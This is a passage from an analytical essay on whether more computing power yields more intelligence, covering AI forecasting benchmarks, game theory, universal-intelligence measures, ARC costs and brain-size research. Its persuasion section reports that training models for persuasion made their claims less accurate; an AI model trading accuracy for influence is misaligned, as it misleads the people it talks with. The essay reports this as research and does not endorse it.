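After three trips, the simple rule that treats all streets alike has a third of the expected squared error of the more detailed rule, but after 36 trips the detailed rule has a quarter of the simple rule's error. These comparisons ignore the small error in the overall average.

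This is a good argument against always using the most elaborate method, but it doesn't show that the robot would be better off with a weaker computer, because a stronger one can run the simple rule too. The robot can also use the extra computation to test both rules on trips it left out of its calculations, or to work out the best mixture of the two, which does better than either. It still needs enough data to compare the rules. If it had visited only one street three times, it couldn't work out how much streets differ, however much processing it did.

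### AI against the best human forecasters

World events look even less predictable than school grades. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that "the task is simply impossible".

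But Tetlock then ran a forecasting tournament with nearer deadlines, and its best participants, whom he called superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days ahead than the other participants were about events 100 days ahead. Much of their success came from breaking each question into the things that could make the answer yes or no. Distant political events may still be impossible to predict, but nearer ones were more predictable than most people had found.

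AI systems have since narrowed the gap with superforecasters. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and AI systems for the probabilities of future events. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best language model's score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, but superforecasters were still 0.017 ahead. The institute expected AI to catch up in November 2026.

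In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often call for judgement about one-off events.

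The comparison has weaknesses. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so the two groups answered different questions and the institute had to adjust for this statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, although their method depends on discussion and updating. The objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

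ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's own probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than they would have by copying it. After correcting for the number of tests, no entry demonstrably beat the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that their lead was 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots made the team worse, and all 274 together scored 12 points below the professionals.

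The best AI systems therefore forecast about as well as the best people. They may have only just caught up, or it may not be possible to predict these events much better. The difficulty of beating the market somewhat supports the second explanation, but about half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left little room for improvement.

To choose an action, an agent also has to predict what would happen if it took each one. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts Alexander consulted thought that AI had improved at these questions but was still behind top superforecasters. An AI that matches people at ordinary forecasting may therefore still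 be worse than them at the predictions that matter most for rational action.

### Experiments take time

Some facts are predictable enough but slow to discover. In the debate with Aaronson, Pinker argued that particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data "at a rate set by the world", so making scientists a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster. Aaronson had allowed for this in the original example, in which the simulated Einstein could propose experiments to human physicists but would have to wait what felt like a very long time for the results.

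Suppose a drug takes two years of thinking to design and three years to test on patients. If the thinking goes a thousand times faster, it takes less than eighteen hours, but the whole project still takes three years. That is only 1.67 times as fast as before, and even infinitely fast thinking wouldn't improve on it.

However, the number of experiments isn't fixed. Suppose an engineer wants to find which of 1,024 temperatures is the lowest that melts a material. Trying them in order from the bottom could take more than a thousand tests. Starting in the middle and ruling out half the remaining temperatures each time takes ten. If each test lasts a day, the second method could save almost three years without making any test faster. Most scientific questions can't be narrowed down this easily, and the saving here comes from a better program, which needs almost no computing power. But when choosing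 the next experiment requires a lot of calculation, a faster computer can also reduce the number of experiments.

Pinker's point means the gain from speed is limited, but it doesn't refute the claim. How limited the gain is depends on how much of the work is waiting, which varies widely between fields.

### Mathematics needs no laboratory

Mathematicians rarely have to wait for data from the world. Whether a conjecture is true depends only on definitions and axioms, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language. If slow data is what holds back fast thinkers in other fields, AI should make its most dramatic progress in mathematics.

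That is roughly what happened in 2026. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI model Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, as AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) recorded. AI had by then solved other important open problems. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gave this as a reason for no longer doubting that language models could produce new insights. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.)

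Forecasters had not expected it. The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Problems, and an American institute offered a million dollars for solving each one. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve any of them that year.

The contrast with ForecastBench fits the view that the environment determines how much intelligence can achieve, but it could have other explanations. Developers can reward a model automatically for a correct proof, while a forecast may take months to score. Mathematical ability also depends on outside data, since language models learn from what human mathematicians have written. The results don't separate the effect of computing power from that of better training methods, but they show that machines can do much better than specialists expected when the evidence is already available.

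### When opponents know how much you can compute

Weather and prime numbers don't change because somebody buys a faster computer. Other agents may, and this can make extra computing power harmful.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. One version has these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
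| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 4 | 1 |

You get one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

Now suppose they play exactly ten rounds, and both know this. Cooperating could be worthwhile if it encouraged the other player to cooperate later. No rounds follow the tenth, so both defect in it. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two players with unlimited computing power therefore get 10 points each, instead of the 30 each they would have got by cooperating throughout.

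In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), the game theorist Abraham Neyman showed that players with limited machines can do better. Each machine has a fixed number of internal states and can use only these to remember what has happened. A machine needs only two states to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for the rest of the game.

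The best reply to this program is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 9 × 3 + 4 = 31 points. To do this, a machine needs ten states, because while the opponent keeps cooperating, the machine can only keep track of the round by changing state. If it returned to an earlier state before defecting, it would repeat the same moves and never defect. The latest a nine-state machine can first defect is the ninth round, which earns 8 × 3 + 4 + 1 = 29 points, less than the 30 it gets by cooperating throughout.

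If neither machine has more than nine states, both can run the two-state program and cooperate in all ten rounds, and neither can gain by switching to another program. If both have ten states, each would gain by switching to a program that defects at the end, so this arrangement is no longer stable.

Neyman also proved the stronger result that, in long enough games, players can come close to full cooperation even when their machines have many more states than there are rounds. But limiting the number of states doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two machines that always defect are also stable.

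This example shows that more computing power doesn't always bring better results. It is consistent with the guarantee for a fixed environment, because here the other player changes programs too. If one player secretly got a tenth state while the other kept the two-state program, the player with ten states would earn 31 points instead of 30. Both players do worse only when both have more power and take it into account.

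The unlimited players are not necessarily less rational. Each makes the best choice given what the other will do, and they do worse because neither can make a believable promise to cooperate. A powerful machine could solve this by provably deleting some of its memory, or the players could sign a contract that punishes defection. The harm therefore comes from having power that others know about and that the agent can't give up. Many real situations offer some way to make a commitment.

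### Persuading people

Heninger and Johnson suggest that if chaos in the brain makes some of a person's behaviour unpredictable, controlling that person precisely over a long period will be harder. They see this as a reason to doubt some writers' fear that a sufficiently intelligent machine could talk anyone into anything, though they regard the extent of such chaos as an open question.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, they had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues, and compared the opinions of participants who had a persuasive conversation with those of participants who had not.

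Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Ten times more training computation was associated with about 1.6 percentage points more change in people's opinions. If that trend continued, a thousand times more would add about five points. Training and instructions had larger effects. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained specifically for persuasion, and up to 27% more persuasive when told how to argue. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Persuasion training made a small model that anyone could download about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

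The methods that most increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. An operator who cares only about changing minds might accept this, while one who wants people to be well informed would not.

Extra computing power has a modest effect in this environment, and most of the available gain comes from other sources. The study is limited because participants were paid to have short conversations with a system they had no particular reason to trust, while persuasion outside experiments often depends on long relationships. A more capable system might be better at building such relationships, or people might become more suspicious of it.

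### One world or many situations?

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, that intelligence is situational. A brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an upbringing and a culture, and improving one part doesn't help much if the others hold it back. A human brain in an octopus's body might not even survive. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop ordinary human abilities. Most people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve anything exceptional, which Chollet took as evidence that circumstances limit what they can do.

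Chollet also appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems (explained in the next section), which show that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. On this view, human intelligence is specialised for human problems, and a machine can't have more general ability than humans because no such ability exists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the same year that agents face only the problems of the real world, not all possible problems, and that in the real world the same physical laws hold everywhere and most things follow regular patterns. Human brains evolved on the savannah without any need to design rockets, yet people have since walked on the Moon, which would be very hard to explain if intelligence worked only in the situations that produced it.

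Yudkowsky's reply convincingly answers the claim that general ability is impossible. The forecasting and mathematics results also support it, since related language models now do well at both tasks, which share little beyond the language and reasoning they require. But we can't infer from the reply how much a particular machine will achieve. A highly structured world can still contain weather that nobody can forecast beyond two weeks and drugs that take three years to test.

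Chollet's examples show that a brain needs suitable surroundings, but not that surroundings alone determine what it can do. A chimpanzee raised in a physicist's house doesn't learn physics, even with the same books and conversation around it as the physicist's children. An AI system without access to laboratories, money or people's cooperation would be limited in many of the ways Chollet describes. But developers routinely connect AI systems to the internet and other software, so these systems already share many of the surroundings that make human intelligence useful.

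## Formal measures of intelligence and how they treat computing power

Yudkowsky answered Chollet by pointing out that agents face real-world problems, not all possible problems. To turn that answer into a measure of intelligence, someone has to decide which environments count and how much weight each gets. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the best-known attempt. It scores an agent in every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives simpler environments more weight.

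### One score for every computable environment

In their set-up, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. For example, the environment might toss two coins in each cycle and give a reward if the agent guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head will be right half the time, while one that always guesses two will be right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent always tries to collect reward, but each environment sets its own goal by determining what earns reward.

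Adding up the rewards requires choosing how many cycles to count. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every cycle from the start. Another spends 80 cycles exploring, earning 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid picking a time horizon by allowing only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent with policy π can expect in environment μ.

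The weight of an environment depends on K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight. This builds in Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts, which IQ tests also assume. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. The agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum over all computable environments:

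Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Suppose there were only two environments, and their shortest programs were 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights are then 1/4 and 1/8.

| | Score in environment 1 (weight 1/4) | Score in environment 2 (weight 1/8) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.1125 = 0.2125 |
| Agent B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225 |

B comes out slightly ahead, although A has the higher unweighted average.

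The weights fall very steeply. If the rules of chess took 5,000 bits to write down, chess would have a weight of about 1 in 10¹⁵⁰⁵. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, can only play chess, so Legg and Hutter rate its universal intelligence as very low. They rank it below a simple agent that records which rewards followed each action and usually repeats the action that brought the most reward. That agent could run on almost any computer, so a machine with far less computing power can score higher on this measure if its program adapts.

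More memory or computation does help such an agent when its program uses it. In one of their examples, the environment gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. The simple agent can't exploit this because it doesn't remember its last action, but an agent that remembers two cycles can. With ten possible perceptions and four actions, a table covering one cycle has 40 entries, one covering two has 1,600, and one covering three has 64,000. Another example is a playground slide. Climbing it gives no reward, but sliding down gives sixteen times the reward for resting at the bottom. An agent that considers only the next reward will keep resting, while one that adds up the next two will climb.

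Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. A practical test would have to use a sample of environments and an approximation to K. Sequence puzzles already work a little like this. In José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, people continue sequences of letters whose complexity the designer has calculated. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12.

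### Why the measure leaves out computing resources

The formula for Υ contains the agent's policy but not the machine that produces it. Other definitions require an intelligent agent to make good use of limited resources. Legg and Hutter consider this requirement "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that it is superfluous if every possible machine has limited resources, and that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't normally call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. For the same reason, they are willing to call an impossibly large look-up table intelligent if it does well in a wide range of environments.

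Legg and Hutter point out that we would not call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. This is a good argument about how people use the word "intelligence". Their claim that resource limits are unnecessary is weaker, because the limits differ between agents, and allowing for that difference may change the result when we compare a person with a building full of computers. Legg and Hutter also consider efficiency, the amount of intelligence an agent gets from each unit of computation, but they treat it as a separate quantity.

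The guarantee about larger machines from section three also holds for Υ, because the weighted sum works like an expected score in a single randomly drawn environment.

However, speed matters less here than in real life, because the environment waits for the agent's reply. A robot that computes for fifteen days before its first move has the same policy as one that makes the same move at once. Speed affects the score only if we give each cycle a fixed length of time and count a late reply as a missed turn. Memory can even replace processing. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a look-up table can come as close as we like to the highest possible score. The table only has to store what the best possible agent would do for a large enough number of cycles, though someone would first have to work out what those actions are.

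### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so to define K we have to choose a reference machine, the universal computer whose programs we measure. Suppose that on another reference machine the program for environment 1 takes 3 bits and the program for environment 2 takes 2. The weights swap, and the scores become 0.4/8 + 0.9/4 = 0.275 for agent A and 0.8/8 + 0.2/4 = 0.15 for agent B. A now has a large lead, although neither agent's behavior has changed.

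Legg and Hutter knew that their measure depends on the choice of reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Any universal computer can run another's programs through a translator, so changing the reference machine can increase K by at most the length of the translator. But even a ten-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

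Leike and Hutter showed that the effect can be as large as the scale allows. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible Υ but could not run on any real computer. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, weights each by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

AIXI needs a reference machine of its own to measure how simple each environment is. Leike and Hutter built one that makes AIXI follow any computable policy they choose. On this machine, a very short program produces an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives no further reward if it deviates. Because the program is so short, AIXI assigns this environment a high probability, and it follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never learns that deviating would not end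 its rewards, because it would have to deviate to find out.

If the chosen policy is bad enough, this version of AIXI gets nearly the lowest possible score when we measure it with an ordinary reference machine. Even unlimited computing power therefore doesn't guarantee a high Υ. On some reference machines, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest score. If the agent's lifetime is fixed, there is a reference machine on which every policy gets the same score.

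These reference machines are obviously contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a reference machine natural. Requiring that it and some standard machine can run each other's programs with short translators doesn't solve this, because a version of the threatening machine needs only ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, and we would still have to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to compare machines by how easily they simulate one another, but proved that the probabilities this method needs don't exist.

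Changing the agent helps somewhat. Tor Lattimore designed one that explores more than AIXI and eventually does as well as possible on average, whichever reference machine is used. But to do this, it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another when we include all computable environments, so we can't use dominance to avoid choosing weights. In economic terms, every policy is Pareto optimal. If agent B dominated agent A, they would have to act differently at some point. We could then construct an environment that leads up to that point and afterwards gives the highest reward forever to an agent that does what A does, and nothing to any other agent. A does better than B in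 that environment, so B can't dominate A.

That is therefore a very weak recommendation. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, even though AIXI would do better than Google's driving system in environments unrelated to driving.

This doesn't contradict section three, where a larger machine could dominate a smaller one. That comparison let each machine use the best program for each case. An agent with a single policy can't do this, because it doesn't know in advance which environment it is in.

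### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved a related result about algorithms that search for a high value by checking places one at a time, never checking the same place twice. If every way of assigning values to places is equally likely, all such algorithms do equally well on average. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) explains that an algorithm that beats blind random search on some problems must do worse than random search, on average, on the rest.

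Suppose there are three boxes, each either empty or containing a coin, which gives eight possible arrangements. An algorithm that may open two boxes fails only if both are empty, which happens in two of the eight arrangements, whichever boxes it opens. Every such algorithm therefore finds a coin in six of the eight arrangements, however much it plans.

However, a faster machine might have time to open all three boxes, and would then find a coin in seven cases out of eight. So computing power can help even here, if it lets the agent check more possibilities. Choosing more carefully which ones to check makes no difference. This is almost the reverse of the chess example, where a better program helped more than a thousandfold increase in speed did.

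Bruce Edmonds and others used the no free lunch theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't treat all environments as equally likely.

Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when the problems in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on the set only if shuffling the values in any of its problems always gives a problem that is also in the set. The problems people face rarely meet this condition. For example, a walker looking for the top of a hill can use the fact that nearby points have similar heights, but shuffling the heights would remove that similarity. If each problem is an arrangement of two possible values in three boxes, only 15 of the 255 possible sets of problems meet the condition. With ten boxes,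 2,047 of about 10³⁰⁸ sets do.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same reply for machine learning. The data people want to learn from have a great deal of structure. If every way of labelling a set of pictures were equally likely, a program could learn nothing from the labels it had seen about the labels on the other pictures. Nearly all long sequences of 0s and 1s lack structure in the same way, and fewer than one in 500 can be generated by a program even ten bits shorter than the sequence itself.

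The actual world, then, isn't a uniform draw from all possible worlds. This means the weights shouldn't be equal, but it doesn't establish that they should be 2^(−K) or which reference machine to use, because a world can be full of regularities without favouring exactly the environments that have short programs in a particular language. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) concludes that researchers should stop looking for a single absolute scale and choose tasks that matter to humans.

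### Programs and their interpreters

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the trouble with AIXI comes from the wider mistake of treating software as a mind that exists apart from any hardware. Bennett calls this "computational dualism", after René Descartes's view that the mind and the body are separate substances. If f₁ is a program, f₂ the interpreter that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ the world, the result is f₃(f₂(f₁)), so a claim about how well f₁ performs means nothing until we specify f₂.

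For example, a delivery program might send the number 1 to make the robot turn left. If somebody installs the same program on a robot that turns right when it receives a 1, the robot may drive into a canal.

Bennett is right that a program has no level of intelligence by itself. But Russell and Subramanian's formula V(l, M, E) already includes the machine M, and bounded optimality compares programs only on a given machine. The reference machine in Υ, which determines how much each environment counts, is also different from the hardware inside a robot. Once we specify the robot's hardware, we know how the robot will behave, but we still have to decide how much weight to give each environment.

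Bennett's own theory treats the agent as part of its environment and a task as a set of inputs with their correct outputs. The best learner picks the "weakest" rule that gets the known examples right, meaning the one that leaves the most possibilities open. Bennett derives an upper limit on intelligence from this, but the limit depends on a fixed vocabulary for describing the world and on the assumption that all tasks in that vocabulary are equally likely. The choice of vocabulary is open to much the same objection as the choice of reference machine. Still, Bennett makes the useful point that greater intelligence would be unlikely to make someone a better driver and gives no advantage in finding meaning in random noise.

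### Computing power as a cost

In his post *Optimization*, Yudkowsky recalls a senior AI researcher who suggested measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. More computing power would then mean more intelligence by definition. Yudkowsky thought this treated the resources a system uses as if they were its results. He compared it to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write, when it is better to do the same job with fewer. He proposed dividing the bits of optimisation an agent achieves (explained in section four) by the resources it uses. On this view, evolution is stupid by human standards because it needed billions of years and an entire planet, even though it produced butterflies, which engineers can't yet build.

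Suppose a program makes a trillion random guesses and keeps the best. It can expect to hit a target that about one guess in a trillion would hit, which is 40 bits. If a faster machine lets it make two trillion guesses, it gains only one bit. Its score per trillion guesses falls from 40 to 20.5, so it is more successful but, by this measure, only about half as intelligent. If the extra guesses didn't improve the result, the score would fall to 20.

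The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, and suggested studying how output changes with each input, as economists do for factories. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky admitted that the division was "handwaving". He compared a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio of bits to operations, but the second is probably much better designed, because the guessing program would need about a trillion trillion guesses to reach 80 bits.

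Yudkowsky fell back on ranking minds by how well they perform with the same resources. This avoids the division, but it leaves many pairs of minds unranked because there is no natural exchange rate between memory and processing. Market prices would supply one, but they depend on the judgement of buyers and sellers. An agent still clearly ranks below another if it uses more of every resource to get equal results.

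If a rat matched human abilities with a hundredth of the resources, it would score the same as a person on Υ but a hundred times higher on Yudkowsky's original efficiency measure. Most people would probably say that the rat was as intelligent as a person and had a much better-designed brain. Efficiency seems to describe the quality of a program better than it describes what an agent can do.

In 1995, the AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence as an agent's ability to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition that Legg and Hutter quote. AIXI wouldn't qualify under this definition, because it has all the computing power it could need. Similarly, a machine that stores the right move for every position in noughts and crosses needs no intelligence to play the game. More computing power can therefore mean that a task no longer requires intelligence. The extra power alone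 doesn't make an agent better at adapting when its resources fall short, although a program that uses the power well might.

### Learning a lot from a little

Chollet counts a different cost. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. Each task contributes roughly

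skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the measure averages these contributions over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much we value each. Priors are the share of the solution that the system had at the beginning, and experience is the relevant new information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution that the system can't get from its starting knowledge and the simplest rule that works in practice.

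Chollet illustrates the difficulty with points on a line. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are "true". That rule fails if the next point is −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A program that stores every point and copies the answer of the nearest one gets it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. Storing the points takes more memory than storing the rule, so in this example extra memory can make a system better at handling new cases.

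Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. One needs 0.4 units of experience and the other needs 1. Under the formula, the quick learner's contribution is its skill multiplied by 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1, and the slow learner's is its skill multiplied by 0.6/(0.2 + 1) = 0.5, so the quick learner is twice as intelligent on this task.

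Computing power doesn't appear in Chollet's formula. A faster machine that learns the same skill from the same examples gets the same intelligence score. Chollet mentions that computation, time and energy could be added to the formula, in which case using more of any of them for the same result would lower the score. Developers can also use computing power to train a system on far more examples. This raises its skill but also its experience, so Chollet describes it as buying performance. More computing power does raise intelligence on this measure when it lets a system run a learning program that gets more skill from the same information.

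A look-up table that contained the right action for every situation would have a very high Υ, Legg and Hutter's measure, but would score almost nothing on Chollet's, because it would have nothing left to learn. By Chollet's definition, the skill of a chess champion who had stopped improving would be only the product of past intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about this definition, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. The doubt seems reasonable, since people are also called intelligent for what they can already work out.

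### What ARC scores cost

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to test this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as counting and the idea that objects hold together. Some puzzles are secret, so developers can't prepare their systems for them. Two people who tried the original secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

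The organisers publish what each system costs to run as well as its score. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), collected results on the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1:

| System | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle | Percentage points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-preview | 75% | $200 | 0.38 |
| The same model with more computation | 88% | More than $1,000 | Less than 0.09 |
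| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 | 152 |
| xAI's Grok 4 Fast | 48.5% | $0.03 | About 1,560 |

Gemini 3 Pro matched the cheaper o3-preview result at about a four-hundredth of the cost. The two are equal if only success matters, but Gemini 3 Pro is clearly ahead when cost also counts.

The two o3-preview results show the disagreement within a single model. When it spent at least five times as much on each puzzle, it did better by the standard of success because it solved more of them, but its score per dollar fell by more than three-quarters. Score per dollar also puts Grok 4 Fast about ten times ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, although Grok 4 Fast solved far fewer puzzles, which is the weakness Hanson pointed out. If we rank one system above another only when it is at least as good on both score and cost, Gemini 3 Pro ranks above o3-preview at 75%, but neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Grok 4 Fast ranks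 above the other.

Cost in dollars is also an imperfect measure of computation, since it depends on chip prices and on what each company charges. We can't use the fall in cost from o3-preview to Gemini 3 Pro to work out how much of the improvement came from better programs.

The second version of the test was harder for machines, although at least two ordinary people solved each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the best of 1,455 teams in a 2025 competition that strictly limited computing power solved 24% of the puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle.

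The third version puts agents into unfamiliar games, where they have to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still plots scores against cost, and explains that true intelligence means not only solving problems but solving them efficiently. It also notes that a model's score typically rises and then levels off as the model spends longer reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a system called Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games in July 2026, at a cost of $2,986. But developers can study those games in advance, so they aren't the test of unfamiliar tasks that Chollet's definition requires.

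### Does more computing power imply more intelligence?

Whether more computing power means more intelligence depends on the definition of intelligence. In the table, "under conditions" means that computing power counts in an agent's favour whenever the agent uses it to get better results of the kind the definition measures. "Never by itself" means that the definition counts computing power against the agent, or treats it as a limit the agent must work within, so an agent that uses more of it to get better results may not count as more intelligent.

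| Definition of intelligence | Does more computing power imply more intelligence? | What happens if results stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth | Always, by definition | Intelligence rises |
| Success at a fixed goal in a fixed environment | Under conditions: the new machine can produce every policy the old one could, and runs a program that does better | No change |
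| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Under conditions: as above, with the score averaged over all computable environments and the reference machine fixed | No change |
| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | Under conditions: the system gets more skill from the same priors and experience | No change, or a fall if computation counts as a cost |
| Yudkowsky's optimisation divided by resources | Never by itself: results must grow faster than resources | Intelligence falls |
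| Yudkowsky's ranking at equal resources | Never by itself: the agent must do better than others with the same resources | The agent ranks lower |
| Wang's adaptation with insufficient resources | Never by itself: the agent must adapt better when its resources fall short | No gain, and some tasks may stop requiring intelligence |

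## Whether greater processing goes with more rational behaviour in people and AI models

If more processing usually brings more rational behaviour, people with larger brains or faster mental speed should tend to behave more rationally, and so should AI models that are larger or reason for longer before answering.

### Brain size and mental speed

In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined studies that compared brain scans with IQ scores, covering 194 groups and more than 26,000 people in total. Among healthy people, brain volume and IQ had a correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

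The correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ is fairly weak. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so people whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average score, on average, about 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points above the mean. Among people with the same brain volume, the standard deviation of IQ is still 14.6 points, almost as large as in the general population. If we pick two people at random, the one with the larger brain will have the higher IQ about 58% of the time.

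The exact figure depends on which studies are included and how they are combined. Pietschnig and colleagues tried hundreds of reasonable combinations and got results from 0.10 to 0.37. Early studies tended to find stronger correlations (the first scanning study found 0.51 among its 20 men), and selective reporting has probably inflated the average a little. Large single samples avoid some of these problems. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a correlation of 0.276 among 18,426 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. The paper also notes that men and women differ substantially in average brain size but very little, if at all, in average intelligence, so other features of the brain must make up for the difference in volume.

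Psychologists measure mental speed with reaction times. In the simplest test, people press a button as soon as a light comes on. In a harder version, they press whichever of eight buttons matches the light. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* cites a review of fifty years of research, which found correlations with intelligence of −0.22 for the simple test and −0.40 for the eight-way choice. The correlations are negative because more intelligent people tend to take less time to react. The harder test predicts intelligence better than brain volume does, but it accounts for only 16% of the variation.

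Reaction time rises with the number of options n roughly as a + b log₂ n, so b is the extra time a person needs for each doubling of the options, or each extra bit of information. Average reaction time predicts intelligence test scores better than b does, although some researchers expected b to be the part related to intelligence. This is evidence against the simple idea that intelligence is the rate at which a brain processes bits.

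*Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* reports that mental speed correlates substantially with scores on untimed reasoning tests, so time limits probably don't fully explain why quick people do better on intelligence tests. Quick people may find it easier to keep the relevant information in mind while they work. Or something else, such as good general health, might make people both quicker and better at reasoning. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* notes that psychologists still disagree about how strong the relation is and what role speed plays.

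### Why elephants don't outthink people

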